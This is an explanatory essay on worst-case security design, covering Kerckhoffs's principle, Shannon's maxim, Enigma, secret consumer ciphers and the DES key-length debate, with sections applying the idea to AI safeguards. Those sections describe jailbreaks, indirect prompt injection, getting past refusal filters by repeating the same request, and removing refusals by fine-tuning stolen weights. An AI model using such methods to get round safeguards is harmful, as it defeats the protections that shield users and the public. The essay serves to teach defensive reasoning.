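# Worst-case security design in cryptography and AI safety

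## What it means to design for the worst case

Worst-case security design means building a protection to withstand an attacker who knows more, has more computing power and is more inventive than the designer expects. The attacker, which formal cryptography calls the adversary, may be any person, organisation or machine. Cryptographers gradually turned this practice into a working rule between 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published his requirements for military ciphers, and the 1990s. Developers and evaluators of artificial intelligence have since adopted it. They apply it to safeguards against misuse, tests of what a model can do, and the files in which a model is stored. Sometimes they also apply it to the model itself, asking what would follow if it worked against its operators.

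Engineers more commonly design for the average case. They estimate the conditions a thing will meet and make it work well under those, with some margin. A bridge designer collects records of wind and traffic, which are a fair guide because the wind doesn't depend on where the bridge is weak. Past records are a much poorer guide to an attacker, whose behaviour changes according to where the protection is weak.

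### Chance and malice

Computer scientists say that a program that must survive random errors runs on "Murphy's computer", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and that one that must survive an opponent runs on "Satan's computer". *Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Anderson and Needham, uses both names. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier also used them in his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, where he described the second case as an opponent trying to make things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

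A bank fraud that Anderson and Needham recount shows how a system that works in ordinary use can fail against a deliberate attack. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work at night, when the central computers were busy, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and stored the result on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it without contacting the bank. This worked for honest customers, but nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. Without breaking the encryption, a criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught others to do the same, at least two criminal trials followed, and the bank moved to fully online checking. A random scratch on the strip would almost never have caused this failure, and no amount of testing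 with ordinary cards and customers would have revealed it.

Random failures also have rates, which an engineer can measure and plan around. The draft textbook chapter *Schneider on Security* (2007; not by Schneier) says that thunderstorms and stray particles striking a chip cause component failures at rates nobody controls, and that operator errors vary with training and the quality of the interface. Attacks, unlike these other causes of failure, respond to incentives. Byzantine fault tolerance runs several copies of a system and outvotes any copy that misbehaves, in whatever way it misbehaves. The chapter calls it an oversimplification to think that this is enough against attackers. One reason is that voting helps if the copies fail separately, as they mostly do under chance, but identical copies have identical flaws, so an attacker who can break one can break them all.

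The same contrast appears in machine learning. An image classifier may correctly identify nearly every stop sign in ordinary photographs, even when the sign is dirty or the light is bad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases in which deliberately chosen alterations made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images had not revealed this weakness.

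### Terms from the two fields

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back again. The key is the secret information that controls this process. Using a different key with the same cipher turns the same plaintext into a different ciphertext. In older schemes, the sender and receiver share one key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The scheme depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. A cryptographic protocol is a short exchange of such messages, such as one that two computers use to establish each other's identity.

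A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text. Chat assistants are language models with further training. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of material, which can specialize the model and can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

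Safeguards are measures that stop a model from being used for harm, such as refusals of that kind and filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the text redirects the model against the user's wishes. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for some attacks that users type in themselves.) Red-teaming is structured testing in which people act as attackers to find flaws before real attackers do.

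### One design against every attack

In ordinary engineering, a design has to work under the expected conditions, as a bridge does. A secure design has to defeat every attack available to the opponent. A single successful attack therefore refutes a claim of security, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, since the next may be of a kind nobody has tried. The defender also has more work than the attacker, because the defender has to block every route and the attacker needs only one.

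No design can withstand every conceivable attack, because an attacker might guess the key by luck or bribe the person who holds it. The designer therefore states a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants, can compute and can do, and claims security only within that model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs.

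A threat model can look paranoid and still be accurate. Anderson and Needham assume an opponent who controls the whole network and can alter messages at will, and they defend this assumption with an example from satellite television. Broadcasters had treated the decoder in the customer's home as part of their own system, but some customers replaced a chip in it with one that blocked the broadcaster's command to cut off non-payers. Such attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

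With the threat model in place, the aim fits in one formula. Let *D* be the set of possible designs, *A* the set of attacks the threat model allows, and *L*(*d*, *a*) the loss when attack *a* meets design *d*. The designer looks for

min over *d* ∈ *D* of [ max over *a* ∈ *A* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ]

The inner part of the formula is the greatest damage that any attack can do to a given design. The designer then chooses the design for which that damage is smallest. This is the minimax rule of game theory, a comparison Claude Shannon drew for ciphers in 1949. The order of the steps matters because the attacker moves second, after seeing the finished design. If loss is 1 for a break and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the logical statement above, since it equals 0 exactly when some design defeats every attack in *A*.

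Minimax and average-case design can rank two products differently. Suppose one filter lets through 1 forbidden request in 1,000, and one of those it misses is a request for help with a biological weapon. Another lets through 1 in 100, but misses only trivial requests. The first filter makes a tenth as many errors, but the second is much better under the minimax rule because its worst error is trivial. An analyst could still use an average by weighting each error by its severity, but would then also need to know how often people will send the dangerous request, and an attacker who has found the gap can send it as often as they like.

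Much depends on the choice of *A*, and it is easy to get wrong in either direction. The surveys Anderson and Needham cite, of banks and of utility meters, found that the great majority of security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management, and that hardly anyone had attacked the cipher directly. One prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of credit on the customer's token but not the price per unit, so people made tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent, and the meter ran almost forever. This example partly supports worst-case thinking, since a designer who had asked what the worst possible token could do might have caught the flaw. It also lends some support to critics who object that worst-case thinking distorts decisions, because defending against the strongest imaginable codebreaker takes effort that could have gone into protecting the price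 field.

### A filter with a small gap

A filter placed in front of a language model to block a certain class of request might miss 0.1% of random inputs. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent tries is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for ten tries, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

After the first success, the 0.1% figure no longer describes this person's situation. A filter that gives the same verdict on the same text will pass the successful input every time, both for the attacker and for anyone they share it with. A better filter doesn't change this pattern by itself. If the developer cuts the miss rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same 63% chance of at least one success. That may be a real obstacle if each try costs money or risks a ban, but it is only a delay if a script can make the tries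 for free.

Real language models differ from the example because they usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a study in which testers repeated requests without changing a word. The success rate was 100% when any answer without the usual refusal phrases counted as a success, 50% when another language model, Qwen3, graded the answers, and 42% in an informal check by hand. Part of the apparent danger therefore came from the scoring, but even the lowest figure means that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. The study leaves open whether repetition brings out harmful knowledge that training had only made less likely to surface, or to some extent just produces garbled text that gets past the grader.

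These three figures also illustrate why the definite loss that the minimax formula requires is harder to specify for a model than for a cipher. An attacker's claim to have recovered a plaintext can be checked against the original, but whether a model's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and here three ways of judging the same behaviour gave three different results.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a developer who tested each attack once would accurately report that 93% were blocked. The 50% figure is a rough one from the trade press, and a real attacker's attempts are seldom independent, since the attacker can learn from each refusal. The calculation still shows why a success rate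 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that success rates for prompt injection have declined over time. It also describes developers adopting defence-in-depth, which combines several safeguards so that the failure of one does less harm. If two filters each miss 0.1% of inputs and their misses are independent, both miss the same input one time in a million, and an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 0.1% chance of success. But if the filters learned from similar examples and miss the same inputs, the second may add almost nothing. Identical copies have the same weakness, and measuring each filter separately on random inputs will not reveal it.

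### Knowledge, resources and inventiveness

The attacker in the filter example tries inputs blindly and has no advantage except persistence. A real attacker may exceed the designer's expectations in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of assumption.

An attacker who knows how the filter works needs fewer tries against the live system. With a copy of the filter, the attacker can search for a gap on a private machine, and the operator's records will contain only the one input that works.

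*Resources* include time, money, computing power, equipment and access. The bank fraud required a card-encoding machine, which the bank had apparently not expected a customer to own. For AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several attacker capabilities, including the ability to query a model and control over some of its training data, the outside material it consults, or its weights. An attacker who controls the weights doesn't need to get around the model's refusals, because fine-tuning can remove them.

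*Inventiveness* is the hardest of the three to write into a threat model. A designer can suppose that the attacker has the blueprints, or a million times the expected computing power, and work out what follows, but can't list ideas that nobody has had yet. Such ideas can take years to arrive. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed a protocol, with a core of three short messages, that let two parties confirm each other's identity using public-key encryption. Specialists studied it for years and found one weakness, which let an attacker reuse old messages. Gavin Lowe found another in 1995, seventeen years after the protocol was proposed. If Alice opened a conversation with a dishonest party, that party could pass her messages on to Bob and convince him that he was talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying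 each one's moves to the other. The attack broke no cipher and needed no unusual computing power, and adding the parties' names to the messages fixed the flaw.

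## Assuming the attacker knows the system

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. This rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, began as advice to the French army about its telegrams. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it as requiring security to depend only on the choice of keys, with everything else, including the algorithm, treated as public.

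### A cipher that the enemy can capture

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, published his two articles in a French military journal in January and February 1883, when the telegraph was changing who used ciphers. Messengers had carried diplomats' coded letters since the Renaissance. *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* (Guillot, 2013) explains that a telegraph network passed messages through many hands at several levels of command, so the army had to protect a whole system of communication.

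In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs argues that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme, but army commanders need one method for an unlimited period and can't change their conventions whenever they like. He sets six requirements for the army's system. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it at will. The system must also suit the telegraph, be light and simple enough for one person to carry and work, and be easy to use under stress.

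By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant the physical part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. His main target was the codebook the French army then used, a kind of dictionary with numbers in place of words. He argued that if too many people held such a book, any battle in which one of them fought might compromise it. This was true even if every clerk was loyal, he added, since capture was enough. He also knew of a theft during Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Lecture notes from Rutgers University list other ways enemies have learned an encryption method, including publication, employees who changed sides and analysis of the ciphertext alone.

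The notes also give what is now the most familiar reason for the principle. Users can easily replace a key, but replacing an algorithm built into millions of devices takes new hardware, new software and new standards. Kerckhoffs also required changeable keys, but he warned against relying on key changes for security. Some of his contemporaries thought a weak cipher was enough, because most orders lose their importance within three or four hours and the army could always switch keys. He answered that a besieged commander's report to a relieving army stays sensitive for much longer. Once the enemy had solved one message, they could also immediately read every other message in the same key. He thought the freedom to change keys was a deceptive advantage in a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that modern readers often forget the clause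 about replacing keys, even though the principle depends on it.

Kerckhoffs anticipated the objection that a cipher with a public method could never be completely unbreakable. He agreed that it could not be mathematically unbreakable, but said that it could be secure in practice. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy is possible, but only with at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which rules out a short memorized key for long messages. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also wanted officers to learn codebreaking so that they would stop making the mistakes that give keys away. Guillot counts 24 works on cryptology published in France between 1883 and 1914, against six in Germany, and credits Kerckhoffs with much of the revival. The count is good evidence of French interest in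 cryptology, but weaker evidence that Kerckhoffs caused it.

### Shannon's defence

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives the standard theoretical defence of the assumption. It models a cipher as a family of reversible transformations *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₘ. The sender chooses key *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and applies *T*ᵢ to the message *M* to produce the ciphertext *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. The enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not which key the sender chose. A cipher with only one key therefore gives no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its only transformation.

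Shannon first adopted the assumption to make the problem mathematically tractable. He then gave two answers to the objection that it is unrealistic because a codebreaker often doesn't know which cipher the sender used.

His first answer is that the model already covers this kind of ignorance. Suppose a codebreaker can't tell whether a message uses a substitution cipher, which replaces letters, a transposition cipher, which reorders them, or a Vigenère cipher, which switches between several substitution alphabets. The codebreaker can treat all three as one larger system whose key has two parts, the type of cipher and the ordinary key for that type. The codebreaker then gives each type a probability based on what is known about the sender's habits.

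This also makes it possible to calculate how much a hidden method is worth. If *H* measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, then

*H*(method and key) = *H*(method) + *H*(key, given the method)

Not knowing which of three equally likely methods was used adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the codebreaker's uncertainty. One more random letter in the key adds log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Even a thousand equally likely methods add only about 10 bits, roughly as much as two extra letters, and they add less if the codebreaker has reason to favour some of them. The sender can also choose a new key for the next message, but a codebreaker who has identified the method knows it for every later message.

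A new cipher wouldn't be on the codebreaker's list, so Shannon needed his second answer. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. It is safe in terms of the minimax formula because giving the attacker more knowledge enlarges the set *A* of possible attacks, and the maximum loss over a larger set can't be smaller. A design that withstands an informed attacker will therefore also withstand one who knows less. "Realistic" is a claim about history, and Shannon offered little evidence for it beyond saying that cryptographers ordinarily made this assumption. A document declassified by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, supports his account of the practice. It distinguishes the "general system" from the "specific key" and calls for a system that stays secure even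 if the enemy knows the general system.

Shannon compared the situation to game theory, which assumes that the opponent finds out a player's strategy. The game of matching pennies shows how a player can guard against this. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who tosses the coin can announce this plan and still expect to win half the rounds, because the opponent doesn't know how the next toss will land. In a cipher, the method corresponds to the announced plan, and the key corresponds to the result of the toss. Cryptographers shorten the assumption to "the enemy knows the system", which Petitcolas calls by its usual name, Shannon's maxim.

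### Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and a panel of lamps. When an operator pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some letters in pairs and then through three wired rotors. A fixed reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by another route, lighting the lamp for the encrypted letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. The daily key specified which rotors to use, their order, and how to set them and the plugboard.

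Enigma's general mechanism was public, since the manufacturer had sold commercial models for years. The military version had its own rotor wiring, which the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski reconstructed in late 1932 from intercepted messages and documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official. German operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and encrypted it twice at the start, which gave him a mathematical relation between the first and fourth letters, the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. He also needed to know the order in which 26 wires entered the rotors. There were 26! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²⁶, but Rejewski correctly guessed that the Germans had used alphabetical order. The large number of possible orders gave little protection because, by Shannon's measure, a secret's strength depends on how uncertain the attacker is about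 it, and alphabetical order was an obvious guess. In July 1939 the Poles shared their results with Britain and France.

The Enigma machine's reflector was convenient because it let the same settings both encrypt and decrypt a message. But it connected each contact to a different one, so the current could not return along the path it came by, and no letter could encrypt to itself. A codebreaker who suspected that a message contained a certain phrase, such as a stock opening in a weather report, could therefore slide the phrase along the ciphertext and reject every position where a letter lined up with itself. At a wrong position, each letter has about a 25/26 chance of avoiding such a match, so a 20-letter phrase has about a (25/26)²⁰, or 46%, chance of avoiding one entirely. This check alone therefore removes more than half of the wrong positions.

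German confidence in Enigma rested largely on the number of possible settings. An army operator could choose and order three of five rotors in 60 ways. The rotors had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions, and ten plugboard cables could pair the letters in about 150 trillion ways. Together these give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, not counting the adjustable rings on the rotors. German naval inquiries into suspicious wartime losses more than once concluded that the cipher was sound and looked for other explanations.

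Most of the Enigma's possible settings came from the plugboard, and codebreakers found ways to avoid searching those. The bombe, a British machine designed by Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, used a phrase suspected to be in the message to test the rotor settings, and discarded those that implied contradictory plugboard connections. This reduced the main search to 60 × 17,576 settings, or about a million. The total number of settings determined how long a brute-force search through every key would take, but the Allies weren't attacking the machine that way. An ordinary substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed other letter, has 26! keys, about 2.5 million times as many as the Enigma, yet people can usually break it by hand by counting how often each letter appears.

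Enigma is a poor example of the dangers of a hidden design. The Rutgers notes slightly overstate this when they conclude that it fell for reasons unrelated to secrecy, because the Allies needed the rotor wiring before they could do much else. But Enigma's daily security was supposed to come from the key, much as Kerckhoffs had asked, and the machine failed his other demand, that the system be unbreakable in practice. Assuming that the enemy has the machine helps only if the designer then works out what a skilled enemy could do with it.

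### Secret ciphers in consumer products

European mobile networks adopted the GSM standard in 1991 and encrypted calls with A5/1 and A5/2, two ciphers whose designs were secret. Researchers reconstructed both from the software built into phones and published them in 1999. According to the Rutgers notes, A5/2 was weak enough to break in real time, and practical attacks on A5/1 followed within a few years. A stronger cipher, A5/3, became a standard in 2002, but most networks kept using A5/1 by default for more than ten years because switching required upgrading every phone and base station in use.

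The Content Scramble System, the film industry's protection for DVDs, lasted an even shorter time. It came into use in 1996 with a secret cipher and a 40-bit key. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two anonymous collaborators worked out the cipher from a software DVD player and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted discs. The cipher then turned out to be even weaker than its short key suggested. The attackers could learn the design without infiltrating the company that created it, because it was inside a product that customers could examine at home.

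These examples support Shannon's claim that designers should expect attackers to learn how a system works, at least for products that millions of people own. They are weaker evidence about equipment that stays under guard. They may also make leaks seem more common than they are, because a cipher that is still secret won't appear in a list of failures.

### Secrecy as an added layer

Critics use the phrase "security through obscurity" for protection that depends on hiding how a system works. Kerckhoffs's principle rules out that dependence, but it doesn't require designers to publish their work. A designer can build a cipher that stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and still keep the design secret. Many governments still keep the ciphers for some of their classified traffic secret, and they may do so even when they expect the ciphers to remain secure if disclosed.

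The argument for this extra secrecy is that it slows attackers down. They have to obtain a device, take it apart and reconstruct the method before they can look for a weakness, and some will give up or make mistakes that expose them. The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic defended a version of this view in 2011. He argued that cryptographers accept that real attackers have limited computing power, yet still assume that an attacker will find any attack that exists. If attackers also have limited skill at finding attacks, making the system harder to understand can provide some protection. The argument is plausible for a single attacker with a deadline. A developer who keeps the workings of an AI filter private can make the same argument, although researchers now often test such defences against attackers who know how they work.

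The delay is worth less if attackers share what they learn. If reconstructing a design takes an amount of work *F* and *n* attackers pool the result, the work per attacker is only *F*/*n*, and it falls close to zero once somebody releases a program like DeCSS. Sharing doesn't make a good key easier to attack in this way, because recovering one user's key doesn't reveal anyone else's. The Rutgers notes estimate that secrecy delayed attacks on the phone and DVD systems by between a few years and a decade. Such a delay can have commercial value, but only if the owner uses the time to prepare a replacement.

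Secrecy also keeps away people who might have reported a flaw. According to lecture notes from Boston University, publicly known security technologies receive more scrutiny, so their flaws are more likely to be found early. The locksmith Alfred Hobbs, who in 1851 publicly picked two British locks advertised as unpickable, wrote in 1853 that dishonest people would probably be the first to use knowledge of a weakness, so honest owners needed that knowledge too. Designers are also poor judges of their own work. Schneier observed in 1998 that anyone can create an algorithm that they themselves can't break. Cryptographers later turned to open competitions for this reason. An organization that keeps its design secret can still get some of this benefit by showing the design to trusted outsiders.

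The dispute over secret designs is mostly about whether delaying attackers justifies losing outside scrutiny, and the answer can differ between an army and a phone company. People disagree much less about which secret security should depend on. Guillot's rule is to keep secret whatever would be easiest to change after a leak. A phone network can issue a new key for each call, but it may need more than ten years to change its cipher, as A5/1 illustrates.

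By the same rule, a key that nobody can change is no better than a secret design. If a manufacturer puts the same permanent key in every device, someone who extracts it from one device can attack all the others, and the manufacturer can't restore security without replacing the devices.

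## Assuming the attacker has more computing power

Even if a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker can find the key by brute-force search, trying keys until one works. This takes computing power but no insight into the cipher. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one halfway through the search. Each extra bit doubles the work. The designer has to choose *n* without knowing how fast the attacker's computers will be in twenty years.

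### The dispute over a 56-bit key

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) sought a single cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM supplied the design, which the Bureau issued in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES had a 56-bit key. IBM had earlier developed a 128-bit cipher called Lucifer, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records that the NSA convinced IBM that a smaller key was enough. It also clears the NSA of tampering with the design, although the design criteria stayed secret.

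Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman thought the DES key was too short. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls first estimating that a machine that could break DES in a week would cost $650 million. He and Hellman later lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that could do it in a day. They made their case in a letter in 1975 and at a government workshop in 1976. *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977) presented it to a wider readership.

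Their machine would start from a short stretch of plaintext and the matching ciphertext. It would encrypt the plaintext under one key after another and stop when the result matched. A million chips would divide the keys among themselves, each testing a million keys per second:

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys

7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² keys per second ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

The average search would take half that time. Diffie estimated the cost at about $5,000 per key, with the machine's price spread over 4,000 keys, or about four and a half years of continuous running. He expected the cost to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

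The official replies appear in the National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). The Bureau's own test equipment would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. The engineers at the workshop, like Diffie and Hellman, estimated that a machine with a million chips could do the search in 20 hours, but they put its cost at $72 million. They thought nobody could have it running before 1990, and gave the project a 10–20% chance of success. They doubted that a $10 chip could do the job, or that anyone could soon buy a million chips that were fast, cheap and reliable.

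Their list also included a slower machine, which attracted less attention. It would cost $13.5 million, be ready in 1982 and try every key in three months. They gave it a 60% chance of success. Three months is too slow for reading battlefield orders, but an intelligence service that wanted a company's long-term plans could have waited.

A second workshop followed in September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that one participant guessed the machine would cost $200 million and believed nobody would ever build it. The participants concluded that 56 bits were adequate for business at the time and that a longer key would be more secure.

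Both sides thought they were being cautious. The officials assumed the attacker had matching plaintext and ciphertext, and Ruth Davis, who headed the Bureau's computer institute, said the cost estimates rested on scenarios that favoured the attacker. But they weren't as cautious about the attacker's budget and motives. Some of them argued from what a sensible organization would probably do. Hellman's letter had conceded that DES was probably secure against commercial attackers. He was worried about intelligence agencies, which might spend the money needed to break a widely used cipher.

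The argument over price mattered less than it seemed to, because two more key bits would have made up for the 3.6-fold difference between $20 million and $72 million. Eight more bits would have raised the price of Diffie and Hellman's machine 256-fold, to about $5 billion, and eight fewer would have cut it to about $78,000. But chip makers at the workshops warned that a longer key would cause delays of a year or two, because the existing design already filled nearly all of a chip. Smid and Branstad, in *The Data Encryption Standard*, add that some feared a change would make the products impossible to export.

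Several participants suggested changing keys more often instead. This limits what an attacker gains from each key, but it doesn't make any key harder to find. A machine that needs 20 hours for a full search covers a twentieth of the keys in one hour. If keys were changed every hour, it would find about one in twenty while they were still in use, and it could find the rest later from recorded messages.

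### The machine of 1998

For two decades the DES key-search machine existed only on paper, while its estimated cost fell. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener used only mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the result as a guess about the future. Diffie recalls Wiener remarking that a director at his telephone-equipment company could have hidden the cost in the budget.

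The security company RSA then offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with DES. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke one in five months in 1997 and another in 39 days in early 1998. US officials still claimed that breaking a single message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months. To refute them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. The work took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine decrypted a message reading "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys" after 56 hours of testing 88 billion keys per second.

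The EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, after its machine had tested about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys, a quarter of the total. At the same speed, a full search would take nine and a half days, and an average one just under five. In January 1999 the machine joined a worldwide network of computers for another contest. The EFF (1999) reported that together they tested more than 240 billion keys per second and that the search took nearly 23 hours.

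Diffie thought the machine mattered more than the volunteer networks that could win contests, because its owner could keep it secret. A spy can't ask thousands of volunteers to help decrypt a stolen message.

These results don't show that Diffie and Hellman's $20 million machine was possible in 1977. Nobody has publicly shown that one existed, and a 1980 estimate quoted by Lenstra in *Key Lengths* was $50 million for a machine that would take two days per search. The users at the 1976 workshops expected the 56-bit key to last 10–15 years, and they were roughly right for attackers with commercial budgets. As late as 1988, Smid and Branstad wrote that most systems had weaknesses far cheaper to exploit than the cipher. But DES remained in use well past those 15 years. Diffie had expected this because people had invested so much in the equipment. An attacker who had recorded a message in 1980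 could decrypt it in 1998.

### How long a key should be

By the mid-1990s, US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie and Wiener, worked out what different attackers could do to keys of that length and to DES. A software industry group whose members had an interest in looser export rules paid for their meeting, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Their paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), sorted attackers by budget and equipment. Some would use spare time on ordinary computers, others would buy FPGAs (chips that a user can rewire for a particular task), and the richest would commission custom chips.

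| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Tiny | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
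| Big company | $10 million | FPGAs | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The times fall steadily as budgets rise because brute-force search divides perfectly among machines. Twice as many chips find the key in half the time, so the cost per key stays the same, at about $38 for a DES key on custom chips. Two students in Paris had already carried out the kind of attack described in the first row, recovering one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in a few days with idle computers at their school.

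Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, so a search takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 times as long. For the $10 million machine that finds a DES key in 6 minutes:

6 minutes × 524,288 ≈ 3.1 million minutes, or about 6 years

The $300 million machine would take about 70 days to find each key, so the agency would get only five keys a year, at about $19 million each.

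For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" used Moore's law, taken to mean that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives 240 ÷ 18 ≈ 13.3 doublings in 20 years. Each doubling cancels one bit of key, so the key needs about 14 bits more than the 75 recommended for protection at the time. The paper rounded the total of 89 up to 90. In 1995 a $300 million machine would have needed about 6,500 years to find a 90-bit key. After 13.3 doublings, a machine at the same price would need about eight months.

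The same rule can be applied to earlier years. DES was about 20 years old, so its 56 bits had originally given as much protection as 70 bits did in 1996. By this estimate, a 61-bit key, five bits longer than DES's, would have been just long enough in 1975 to make the search infeasible.

Some forecasts overestimated how fast machines would become. Diffie recalls that Robert Jueneman predicted in 1981 that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a DES key in two seconds. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a machine with that budget would take six minutes, 180 times as long. A designer who believed Jueneman would have made the key only seven or eight bits longer than necessary.

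Lenstra turned the rule into a formula. He assumed that DES gave adequate commercial protection in 1982, the year of its first scheduled review, and added one bit for every 18 months after that:

bits needed in year *y* = 56 + 2(*y* − 1982)/3

By this formula, 80 bits were adequate until 2018, and about 85 are needed in 2026. Lenstra warned against treating such figures as precise or using the formula much beyond 2050. The formula also sets a lower standard than the 1996 study, because it requires only the protection that businesses accepted in 1982.

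Bitcoin mining shows roughly how much computing people can now assemble for one purpose. Miners compete by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and since 2025 the network has computed roughly 10²¹ of them per second. A machine that tested keys at that rate would try all 2⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ possible 90-bit keys in about two weeks. Mining chips can't test keys because they compute only one function, so an attacker would have to build comparable equipment for the cipher at enormous expense. Still, 90 bits no longer look safe against the largest effort one can imagine. A 128-bit key would take the same machine about 11 billion years, so even a large error in the estimated hash rate would make no practical difference.

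NIST now sets a minimum strength of 112 bits for US federal use and plans to require 128 bits after 2030. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES, has no key shorter than 128 bits. These lengths allow for error as well as faster computers. Blaze and colleagues assumed that no attack would be quicker than trying every key, but noted that cryptographers considered this assumption rash and that many would make keys at least twice as long, which adds little computation to encryption. Quantum computers would also change the calculation of how long keys need to be.

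### Unlimited computing power

All these key lengths depend on a guess about the attacker's computers. The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no such guess, because it stays secure even if the attacker can try every key instantly. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, use it once and then destroy it. Gilbert Vernam patented a version for telegraph tape in 1919.

To encrypt by hand, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, subtracting 26 if the total is more than 25. Suppose the message is MARCH and the random key is QXFTJ.

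| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
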